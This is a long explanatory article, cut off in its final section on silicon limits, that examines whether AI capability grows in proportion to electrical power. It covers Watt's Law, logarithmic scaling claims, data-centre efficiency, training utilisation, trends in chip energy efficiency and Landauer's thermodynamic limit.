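# Does AI capability scale linearly with energy?

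## The claim that intelligence grows with power

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large amounts of computing, which takes electricity. Most of what people now call AI consists of large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast quantities of text and then produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train and run these models in data centres, on specialised chips that do simple arithmetic very quickly. A single arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOPs. By mid-2026, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

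Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so one watt for one second is one joule. A model uses energy during training and inference. In training, the developer's chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training text well. The total number of operations is the training compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and inference compute includes any extra reasoning the model does before it answers. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the chips allow.

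Several writers have said something close to the claim that doubling a system's power would make it twice as able. The idea is appealing because every operation uses energy, which makes watts seem like a proxy for intelligence. These writers differ considerably on what they think more power provides.

### Who makes the claim

Maryam Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a policy version of this claim in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* (2026). She proposes a successor to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, so computers improved without running much hotter. That stopped in the mid-2000s, and Cope argues that electricity has since become the binding constraint on AI. Under Watt's Law, AI capability scales with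 available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system (chips, memory, networks, software and day-to-day operation). She presents it as a rule of thumb, not a law of physics.

Her measure is tokens per joule. Power is joules per second, so multiplying it by tokens per joule gives tokens per second. By this measure Watt's Law is true by arithmetic, but only as a statement about how many tokens a data centre produces. A token from a model that cannot do algebra counts the same as one from a model that proves theorems. If the weaker model is smaller, it will usually produce more tokens per joule, so replacing the stronger model with it would raise the score.

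Chip makers use the same measure for a commercial purpose, to which it is better suited. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told his company's annual conference that every data centre has a fixed power supply, so tokens per watt decide its revenue. (Strictly, the quantity is tokens per second per watt, which *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) shows is the same as work per unit of energy.) Huang (2026) also said in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang* that "the smarter the AI, the lower your throughput." He measured smartness by the speed of each response, reasoning that a faster system can run a larger model, or think for longer, in the same waiting time. Speed is a loose proxy for ability, but the trade-off is real, and it means that output at fixed power can fall while ability rises.

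Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and AI hardware, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that intelligence is "proportional to the net compute spent on training", given a sufficiently flexible design and a learning method that works. His main example is the human brain, which he regards as a primate brain with about ten times the training compute, enough to produce language. He attributes a factor of three to size, another factor of three to a longer childhood, and a little more to changes in design. But Cannell gives no unit for intelligence, and a single tenfold increase in compute with a striking result is consistent with almost any curve.

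His subject was takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If capability rises in proportion to power and little else raises it, AI can surpass people only as fast as someone builds power stations and chips. If better algorithms or better chips can raise capability with the same power supply, an AI that improves them could speed up its own progress without waiting for more power stations.

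Cannell made the hardware half of this argument in an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks the brain's energy efficiency is close to the practical physical limit, which would leave computers little room to improve after matching it. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than that limit, computers could keep improving by about that factor, and an AI might make two decades of such progress in a much shorter time. A commenter on the later essay objected that a superintelligence could be the size of a factory and use the output of a whole power station. The objection has force against any argument from efficiency alone, but it assumes that much more power produces much more capability.

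Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a much flatter relation. In a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into building and operating it. By resources he mainly means data and the computing needed for both training and inference. He repeated the statement to a US Senate committee in May (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). Under a logarithmic relation, going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds as much intelligence as going from 10 to 100, although the second step takes ten times as many additional resources. Altman names no unit of intelligence either. Because his resources include data, a developer who adds only electricity and chips would not necessarily get the full gain.

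In the same post, Altman says that the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", though he gives no measurements to support this. If intelligence is the base-ten logarithm of resources, and each added unit of intelligence multiplies value by ten, then value is proportional to resources. If each unit multiplies value by more than ten, value grows faster than resources. Any test of linear scaling therefore has to specify whether it measures ability or the value of that ability, because the result can depend on that choice.

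### From watts to capability

The steps between an electricity supply and a capable model fit into two lines:

**operations = power × time × share of power reaching the chips × utilisation × peak FLOP per joule**

**capability = F(algorithmic efficiency × operations)**

In the first line, power multiplied by time gives the energy that the data centre uses. Only part of it reaches the chips, less than half according to Ostrovsky, and cooling takes a large share of the rest. Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips sustain on real work. It is below one because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Peak FLOP per joule, a property of the hardware, is the number of operations a chip performs per joule at peak speed.

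For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 8.6 × 10¹⁴ joules. If 45 per cent of that energy reaches the chips, and the chips sustain 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹² operations per joule, the data centre performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, close to Ostrovsky's figure for a leading model.

The second line describes training, though operations spent at inference can also raise what a model achieves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a developer can double effective compute with twice the chips or with a method twice as efficient.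 Treating the two as interchangeable is a simplification, because some methods help large models more than small ones. F is the function that turns effective compute into capability, and the two lines don't specify its shape.

Economists describe such a shape by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. A proportional relation has an elasticity of one. In the first line, the elasticity of operations with respect to power is one by construction, because ten per cent more power gives ten per cent more operations when the other factors stay fixed. They may not stay fixed. Cope notes that utilisation collapses when the network between chips becomes congested, a risk that grows with the size of the cluster. With those factors fixed, the elasticity of capability with respect to power equals the elasticity of F,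 because elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Capability is therefore proportional to power only if F is a straight line through zero.

### Three shapes of growth

Suppose input and output both start at 1. The output then grows as follows under a proportional relation, two power laws (the input raised to a fixed exponent), and a logarithm that adds one unit for each tenfold rise in the input.

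| Input | Proportional | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Power law, exponent 0.1 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 | 4 |

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in input multiplies the output by the same factor, and the elasticity equals the exponent. A logarithmic curve instead adds the same amount each time, so the proportional gain shrinks as the output grows. In this example, its elasticity falls from 0.43 at the start to 0.11 when the input reaches 1,000. Doubling the output takes twice the input if the relation is proportional, four times if it is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and about a thousand times if the exponent is 0.1. On the logarithmic curve, raising the output from 1 to 2 takes a tenfold increase in input, from 2 to 4 a further hundredfold, and from 4 to 8 a further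 ten-thousandfold.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent. In the column for exponent 0.1, the successive gains are 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. With noisy measurements over a thousandfold range, a logarithm with smaller steps would fit nearly as well. Both are easy to distinguish from a proportional relation.

### What a tenfold rise in power could mean

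If the 100-megawatt developer raises its power supply to a gigawatt but keeps the same kind of chip, the same 100 days of training and the same algorithms, it can run ten times as many chips. Training compute then rises from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 1.6 × 10²⁷. With technology fixed, the effect on capability depends only on F, which researchers can study by training models of different sizes with the same method.

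The historical record of power and capability can look linear whatever the shape of F. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the company's growth in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the figures. Computing capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, while revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to an expected $20 billion or more. Revenue therefore rose almost linearly with capacity, at about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. But revenue depends on how much people buy as well as how good the product is, and demand is itself a reason to install capacity. A gigawatt could also do more in 2025 than in 2023 because chips and algorithms had improved. According to Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* (2025), the operations used in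 frontier training have grown by 4 to 5 times a year, while power has grown by 2.2 times. At those rates, a tenfold rise in power takes about three years and brings roughly 60 to 110 times the operations, compared with ten times if technology stayed fixed.

The developer must also decide whether to use the gigawatt for more copies of the existing system or for a better one. For copies, the proportional claim holds almost trivially, because ten times the chips run ten times as many copies, which do ten times the work. At the hearing where Altman submitted his logarithmic claim in writing, he also said that the abundance of AI would be "limited by the abundance of energy". Luccioni (2025) quotes this remark in *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy* to criticise the industry's pursuit of scale. Altman's two statements are compatible, because the spoken one concerns how much AI there is and the written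 one concerns how intelligent each model is.

Increasing training and inference compute together can raise a model's output more than proportionally. In Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assume that doubling inference compute I doubles output, because it doubles the number of copies. They also assume that a developer can cut training compute T by a factor x without losing output by raising inference compute by a factor xᶜ, for some constant c. Output is then proportional to I × Tᶜ. In earlier work, they estimated c at around one, with substantial uncertainty. If c is one, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

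The result depends on stable prices and on a trade-off that in practice spans only a few orders of magnitude. It also concerns quantities such as lines of code of a given quality, so it doesn't apply to tasks that the model can't do however many copies run. Where a reliable checker exists, however, extra copies can solve problems that a single attempt would usually miss. In this method, called repeated sampling, many copies attempt the same problem and the checker keeps the best answer. Erdil and Besiroglu list it among the ways to substitute inference for training.

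## From electricity to operations

Epoch AI estimates that about 40 per cent of the power entering an AI data centre reaches the chips that train and run the models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. The estimate is for a site at peak load and relies largely on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200, a recent server system. For every watt that its GPUs draw, the rest of the server uses 0.53 watts for ordinary processors, storage and the links between GPUs. The switches that connect the servers, and the computers that manage them, add 14 per cent to that total. Cooling, lighting and losses in converting the grid's electricity add 40 per cent to the resulting figure. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts from the grid for each watt used by a GPU (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), so the GPUs use 41 per cent of its power.

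At other sites, a larger share of the power reaches the chips. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI, gives figures for the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in late 2022. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. The power per chip rises to 1,275 watts in a typical server of eight and to about 1,500 watts in a large cluster, where the chip's share is therefore 47 per cent. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives 50 to 60 per cent for the very large data centres of the biggest cloud companies. Much of the difference probably comes from cooling, since air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two. Raising the chips' share from 40 to 60 per cent would give a developer 1.5 times the operations from the same supply.

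A chip's design limits how many operations it can perform per joule. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule when it stores each number in 16 bits, the format most developers have used to train their models, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The chip reaches that peak only while numbers arrive from memory fast enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the requirement in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions per second but can move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second to and from its main memory, so it has to use each byte about 300 times to reach its peak. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training, allows that much reuse if the tables have at least 900 or so rows and columns, but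 with smaller tables part of the chip is idle.

This kind of idle time, together with delays between chips, keeps the utilisation of most large training runs at 30 to 40 per cent, according to EPRI.

### One gigawatt for 100 days

These figures make the tenfold example from the previous section more exact. The table covers 100 days of training at one gigawatt, first with the H100 and then with Nvidia's B200, which EPRI rates as 62 per cent more efficient. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which accounted for most new spending on AI chips by 2026.

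| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy entering the site | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules |
| Energy reaching the GPUs (40%) | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ joules | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ joules |
| Peak FLOP per joule, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The H100 result is slightly higher than the previous section's 1.6 × 10²⁷ because that section used rounder inputs. The site would need about 570,000 H100s or 400,000 B200s.

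We can check the second column against Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If cooling and losses add 40 per cent, a gigawatt at the grid connection would support the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is about a fifth more than the table gives, which is well within the uncertainty of the inputs. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

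Going from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt gives close to ten times the operations. Chips and cooling systems do not become less efficient just because a developer installs more of them. Utilisation is the factor most likely to change, because all the chips in a training run work on one model and have to exchange results.

### Why the line bends

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate how to change each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) to reduce the error. They average those changes over the batch and update the model. A step can't begin until the previous one has finished, and within a step the model's layers have to run in order. A developer with ten times the chips therefore has to split each step into smaller pieces.

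A developer can divide training among groups of chips by giving each group its own share of the batch, splitting the weight matrices inside a layer, or assigning different layers to different groups. All three methods require chips to exchange data. If the model and the batch stay the same size as chips are added, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange, and eventually the network limits the speed of training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation then to be roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the chips would give 4.6 to 5.6 times the operations, an elasticity of between two thirds and three quarters.

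Experiments have found the same tendency. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) examined training in which each group of chips handles part of the batch and stores only part of the model. Communication dominated at large scale and lowered utilisation, whatever the size of the model. The problem was worse on newer hardware, because a faster chip gains little unless the network speeds up as well. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a server with eight H100s does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as its predecessor with eight A100s, but has only twice the network bandwidth. The 2024 paper also found that splitting the model itself between chips becomes a workable alternative at this scale, so part of the loss depends on how the developer divides the work.

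**Batch size.** A larger batch gives every chip more to do between exchanges, which would solve much of the problem if batches could grow without limit. The purpose of a batch is to average out the noise in individual pieces of text, and at some point the average is precise enough. Researchers call that point the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

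**progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

Raising the batch from a hundredth of the critical size to a tenth takes ten times the operations per step and gives 9.2 times the progress. The next tenfold increase, up to the critical size, gives 5.5 times the progress, and the one after that gives only 1.8 times. The chips perform all those operations, so a count of FLOPs would show no loss, but most of the last increase is wasted. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the largest batch a cluster can handle may be a poor choice.

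The critical size grows as training runs grow, but more slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.5. They also cite a study that found an exponent of 0.33, which would multiply it by about 2.1. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. If the number of tokens grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule when developers enlarge the model and its training text together, the earlier fit implies a factor of about 1.7 for the same increase in compute.

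Under the same rule, a tenfold increase in training compute means 3.2 times as many tokens. With batches only 1.5 to 2.1 times as large, the run needs 1.5 to 2.2 times as many steps. To finish in the same 100 days, the cluster has to complete each step in roughly half to two thirds of the time, even though the model is larger.

Developers can recover some of this. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly and tracked how it changes during training. They started with a small batch and enlarged it as the critical size grew. This brought a one-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss (average error in predicting text) than its original training run had reached, in 43 per cent fewer steps.

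**Time per step.** Each training step takes a minimum amount of time, no matter how many chips a developer buys. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and sending a message between chips also takes microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for both. In their simplified model with 100 blocks of layers, each step contains 400 multiplications that must happen in sequence, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A 100-day run therefore has room for at most 2.4 billion steps. With four million tokens in each batch, that is about 10¹⁶ tokens, and training a model of suitable size for that much text would take about 3 × 10³¹ operations. Adding more chips wouldn't raise this limit for a 100-day run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own estimate for a three-month run is about 10³¹ operations.

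The gigawatt run is far from that wall. With the same batch size, it would take one step about every 0.4 seconds, more than a hundred times the minimum. The network becomes a problem much earlier. With 2024 technology, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to start falling at around 10²⁸ operations. The gigawatt run with H100s, at 2 × 10²⁷, is below that level, and a 10-gigawatt run would be above it. If operations rise in proportion to power up to 10²⁸ and with an elasticity of two thirds to three quarters after that, a 10-gigawatt run would perform about eight times as many operations as a one-gigawatt run.

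These thresholds could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because they depend on the square of several uncertain quantities. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived them from a theoretical model, since a direct test would need millions of GPUs. Faster links between servers, already on sale when they wrote, would move the first threshold from 10²⁸ to about 10³⁰. Much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might move it further, if such models train well. However, the calculation is optimistic in leaving out some communication and assuming an even division of work.

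So far, utilisation has not fallen as clusters have grown. EPRI sees no clear trend, and Epoch AI found a rise of about 10 per cent a year, though from only 22 models. At the cluster sizes developers have already used, operations have therefore stayed nearly proportional to power for a given chip and run length.

### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power in one place can connect several data centres and train one model across them. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. A 2025 report by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, describes an illustrative 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres (summarised in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*).

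Distance between sites is a minor problem if each site holds a whole copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then need to combine their results only once per step, and a step takes 0.4 seconds in the gigawatt example, while a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres. That delay would make training impractically slow if the sites had to exchange results after every layer. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because each site has to receive up to two numbers for every parameter at every step, and a model suited to the gigawatt run would have about four trillion parameters. The developer therefore needs a lot of fibre between sites, or a method that synchronises less often.

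Spreading a training run across several sites gives developers access to more power, but it doesn't change the chips' FLOP per joule, and any waiting between sites lowers utilisation. Sevilla and Troynikov think developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Operations per joule since 1950

So far we have assumed that the chip stays the same as power increases. But the number of operations per joule has also grown, a trend known as Koomey's law after Jonathan Koomey. From 1950 to 2000 it doubled every 1.57 years, which is growth of 55 per cent a year. Since 2000 it has doubled every 2.6 years, or 30 per cent growth a year, according to EPRI. Over 50 years, the first rate would multiply efficiency by almost four billion and the second by about 600,000.

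Much of the slowdown came when transistor voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of its voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how engineers could lower the voltage in step with a transistor's size. If they made every dimension 1.4 times smaller, the capacitance and voltage would each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the energy per switch by 1.4 cubed, or about 2.7. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down because transistors at still lower voltages leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same reduction in size cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4.

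The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster than that of computers in general. Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, FLOP per joule rose by 40 per cent a year, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 60 per cent. Among a broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023, it rose by 26 per cent a year. The larger sample is statistically firmer, but it includes many chips that no leading developer would use. Gains in the newest chips vary too much to show which estimate is better. The B200's 62 per cent advantage over the H100 took two years, or 27 per cent a year, while a recent Google chip improved on its predecessor by 67 per cent in little more than one year. A tenfold improvement takes about seven years at 40 per cent a year and ten years at 26 per cent.

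Some gains can recur with each generation of chips, at least until they approach a physical ceiling, but others, such as those from smaller number formats, are available only once. A chip can do about twice as many operations per joule on paper with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because each number takes half the storage and simpler circuits. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8 bits. In the gigawatt example, a full doubling would take the B200 from 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations to 6.3 × 10²⁷. But a developer who starts at 16 bits can halve the format only four times before reaching a single bit, and training may suffer well before that. The operations are also less exact, so twice as many of them may not be twice as useful. Tensor cores, which are circuits designed specifically for multiplying tables of numbers, gave another one-time gain when chip makers introduced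 them. Epoch AI counts both gains as additions to the underlying trend in chip speed, which was 36 per cent a year in a fixed 16-bit format.

Eliminating the losses between the grid and the finished operation would also bring only a limited gain. If every watt in the gigawatt example reached a GPU, and every GPU always ran at its peak, the site would do 6.25 times as many operations. The full gain is unattainable because chips need cooling and networks, and even that would equal less than six years of chip improvement at 40 per cent a year.

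### What drives the growth in training compute

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, the main manufacturers had sold enough AI chips to draw about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre. This is the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw around 70 per cent of their rated power on average.

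The largest single site in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One site could therefore supply the gigawatt example today, though its owner may divide that power among many tasks. Individual training runs have used much less. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and xAI trained Grok 3, released in 2025, in a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. The yearly growth of 2.2 times mentioned earlier refers to the power used for such runs, not the largest site.

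Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That multiplies capacity by 3.3 each year, compared with 2.3 for power, which implies that operations per joule multiplied by about 1.4 each year. This agrees with the trend for individual chips, which supports the estimate, though the two aren't fully independent because Epoch AI works out some sites' power from the number and type of their chips.

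Training compute has grown faster still, by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, because runs have also become longer. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The table combines the trends, and its last column shows how much each factor changes in the 2.9 years that power takes to rise tenfold.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth while power rises tenfold |
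|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| FLOP per joule, fixed format | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Length of run | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| **Training compute, from these three** | **4.3 times** | **71 times** |
| Move to 8-bit numbers, over five years | 1.15 times | 1.5 times |
| **Training compute, with the move to 8 bits** | **5.0 times** | **107 times** |

EPRI assumes that 8-bit numbers will double efficiency by 2030, with the gain spread evenly over five years. The other rows are historical trends from overlapping but different sets of models, so the close match with the measured growth of training compute is partly luck. EPRI also cautions that the factors influence one another. A developer with a more efficient chip may use it to train a larger model instead of saving power.

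Because chips have improved and training runs have become longer, a chart of past training compute against power would suggest an elasticity of 1.85. Energy is a fairer comparison because it accounts for the length of a run. The energy used in a leading training run has grown about 3.1-fold a year, and only the remaining factor of 1.4 in annual compute growth comes from doing more computation with each joule.

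Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. If a run is long enough, a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. Extending the run in the gigawatt example from 100 days to nine months would give a one-time 2.7-fold increase in compute. After that, if FLOP per joule kept rising by 1.4 times a year, power would have to grow by 3.1 times a year, up from 2.2, for training compute to keep growing by 4.3 times a year. If power growth stayed at 2.2 times a year, training compute would grow by only about 3.1 times a year.

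## Physical limits on operations per joule

If chips kept gaining 40 per cent in FLOP per joule each year, the number of operations a developer could perform with a fixed power supply would grow about tenfold every seven years. That can't continue forever, because ordinary computers destroy information as they work, which releases heat. Thermodynamics therefore limits the operations per joule of any such machine, whatever it is made of. The limit for current types of silicon chip is more than ten thousand times lower.

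### The heat from erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the thermodynamic minimum in 1961. His argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings can't fall on average. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. When all the states are equally likely, the formula is

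**entropy = k × ln(number of possible states)**

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. If a computer resets the cell to 0 regardless of what it held, only one state remains. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the cell has lost all its entropy, and the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. They gain entropy by absorbing heat, and the heat required is the entropy multiplied by the temperature T. This gives the Landauer limit:

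**least heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2**

At 300 kelvin (27°C) the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

A circuit can erase information without any instruction to delete anything. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so a circuit that keeps only the output has lost information. Frank (2019) explains in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that a completely random bit is already entropy, so moving it from the computer into the surroundings need not raise the total. The unavoidable energy loss comes from discarding bits that are correlated with other bits in the machine. Intermediate results depend on the inputs, so an ordinary chip loses energy this way all the time.

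The heat from one erasure is too small to measure with a thermometer, and physicists had no good test of the limit for about fifty years. They now track a single particle and calculate the heat from its path and the forces on it. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment in which the memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switched rapidly between two spots and held the bead at one of them, so the left spot could stand for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the spots. They then moved the water to drag the bead to the left, and restored the barrier.

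They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting and averaged the heat over only the runs in which the bead ended on the correct side. The average came closer to the limit as the erasure became slower. Their data fit a constant of 0.72 kT plus a term inversely proportional to the duration, and the predicted constant is kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) also confirmed the limit with a single particle.

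### Why fast, reliable erasure costs more

By the fit of Bérut and colleagues, a 30-second erasure released about 1.4 times the minimum heat, and a five-second erasure 3.3 times. Part of the reason is the size of the bead, which moves slowly through water. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least possible heat when the experimenter has full control of the forces on the particle:

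**least heat = kT × (ln 2 + a × t₀ ÷ t)**

Here t is the time allowed for the erasure, t₀ is roughly the time the particle would take to drift across the memory cell unaided, and a is between 0.5 and 2. Halving the time doubles the excess over the Landauer limit. A smaller memory cell, with a shorter t₀, can erase faster for the same heat. The excess heat in earlier experiments was three to six times the lowest possible value, so much of it came from the method of erasure.

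Very fast erasure can use more energy than this formula suggests. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) shows that the extra energy can grow much faster than in inverse proportion to the time. Slowing down doesn't always help in real hardware either. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) reports measurements on working memory cells in which heat rose with duration. A likely reason is that such cells leak current for as long as they are switched on.

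Reliability also takes energy. Random thermal motion sometimes pushes a bit over its barrier, and the chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises. In simulations of the bead experiment, the bead stayed in the correct state about 94 per cent of the time with a barrier of 8 kT and about 99 per cent with a barrier of 15 kT. A computer must be far more reliable. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) assume that thermal motion makes 10¹² attempts per second to flip the bit in their device. At that rate per bit, a chip with 80 billion bits would have about 340,000 accidental flips per second with a barrier of 40 kT, but only about one a year with a barrier of 70 kT.

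A barrier of 70 kT is about a hundred times the Landauer limit. In principle, a machine can avoid losing that energy at every erasure by lowering and raising the barrier slowly and recovering nearly all of the energy, as in the bead experiment. Conventional transistors switch abruptly and turn almost all of the energy into heat.

Fridman and colleagues came close to the limit with a much faster memory than the bead. It stores a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. They cooled a niobium film to 4.2 kelvin, drove a vortex back and forth between two resting places, and calculated the work from its motion. This wasn't a true erasure, because the vortex started each cycle from a known position, so they fitted a simulation to the measurements and used it to simulate erasure. The simulated erasure took about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations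 per second. They expect that such a memory could run at up to 250 million operations per second, using about ten times the limit per operation.

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 kelvin it is a seventieth of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat back to room temperature, which cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need much more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, likewise notes that the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once cooling is included.

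### From erasures to FLOPs

Converting the limit into FLOP per joule requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates this for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses about eight bits. The note allows a little more for intermediate steps, bringing the total to ten erasures and the ceiling to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

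Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, but doesn't give the number format for this estimate. The B200 performs 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, and would perform about 4.6 × 10¹² at 8 bits if halving the number of bits doubled its output. That 8-bit figure is 6.8 orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

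All present circuits perform far more than ten erasures per operation, since a multiplier contains many gates and discards information at most of them. Frank points out that thermodynamics does not require this. In principle, a physical system can pass from the old state of a whole logic circuit to the new one in a single slow step, without a separate energy loss for each gate. The 3 × 10¹⁹ figure is therefore a limit for machines that discard their inputs but waste nothing else.

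### The ceiling for silicon chips

Nearly all processors today use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), in which transistors represent 0s and 1s by holding or releasing electric charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient it can become. They consider an operation on 4-bit numbers, the smallest format in which researchers have proposed to train models, and add up the energy that its transistors and wires use:

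**transistor energy = energy per switch × number of switches**

**wire energy = capacitance per metre × length per wire × number of wires × voltage²**

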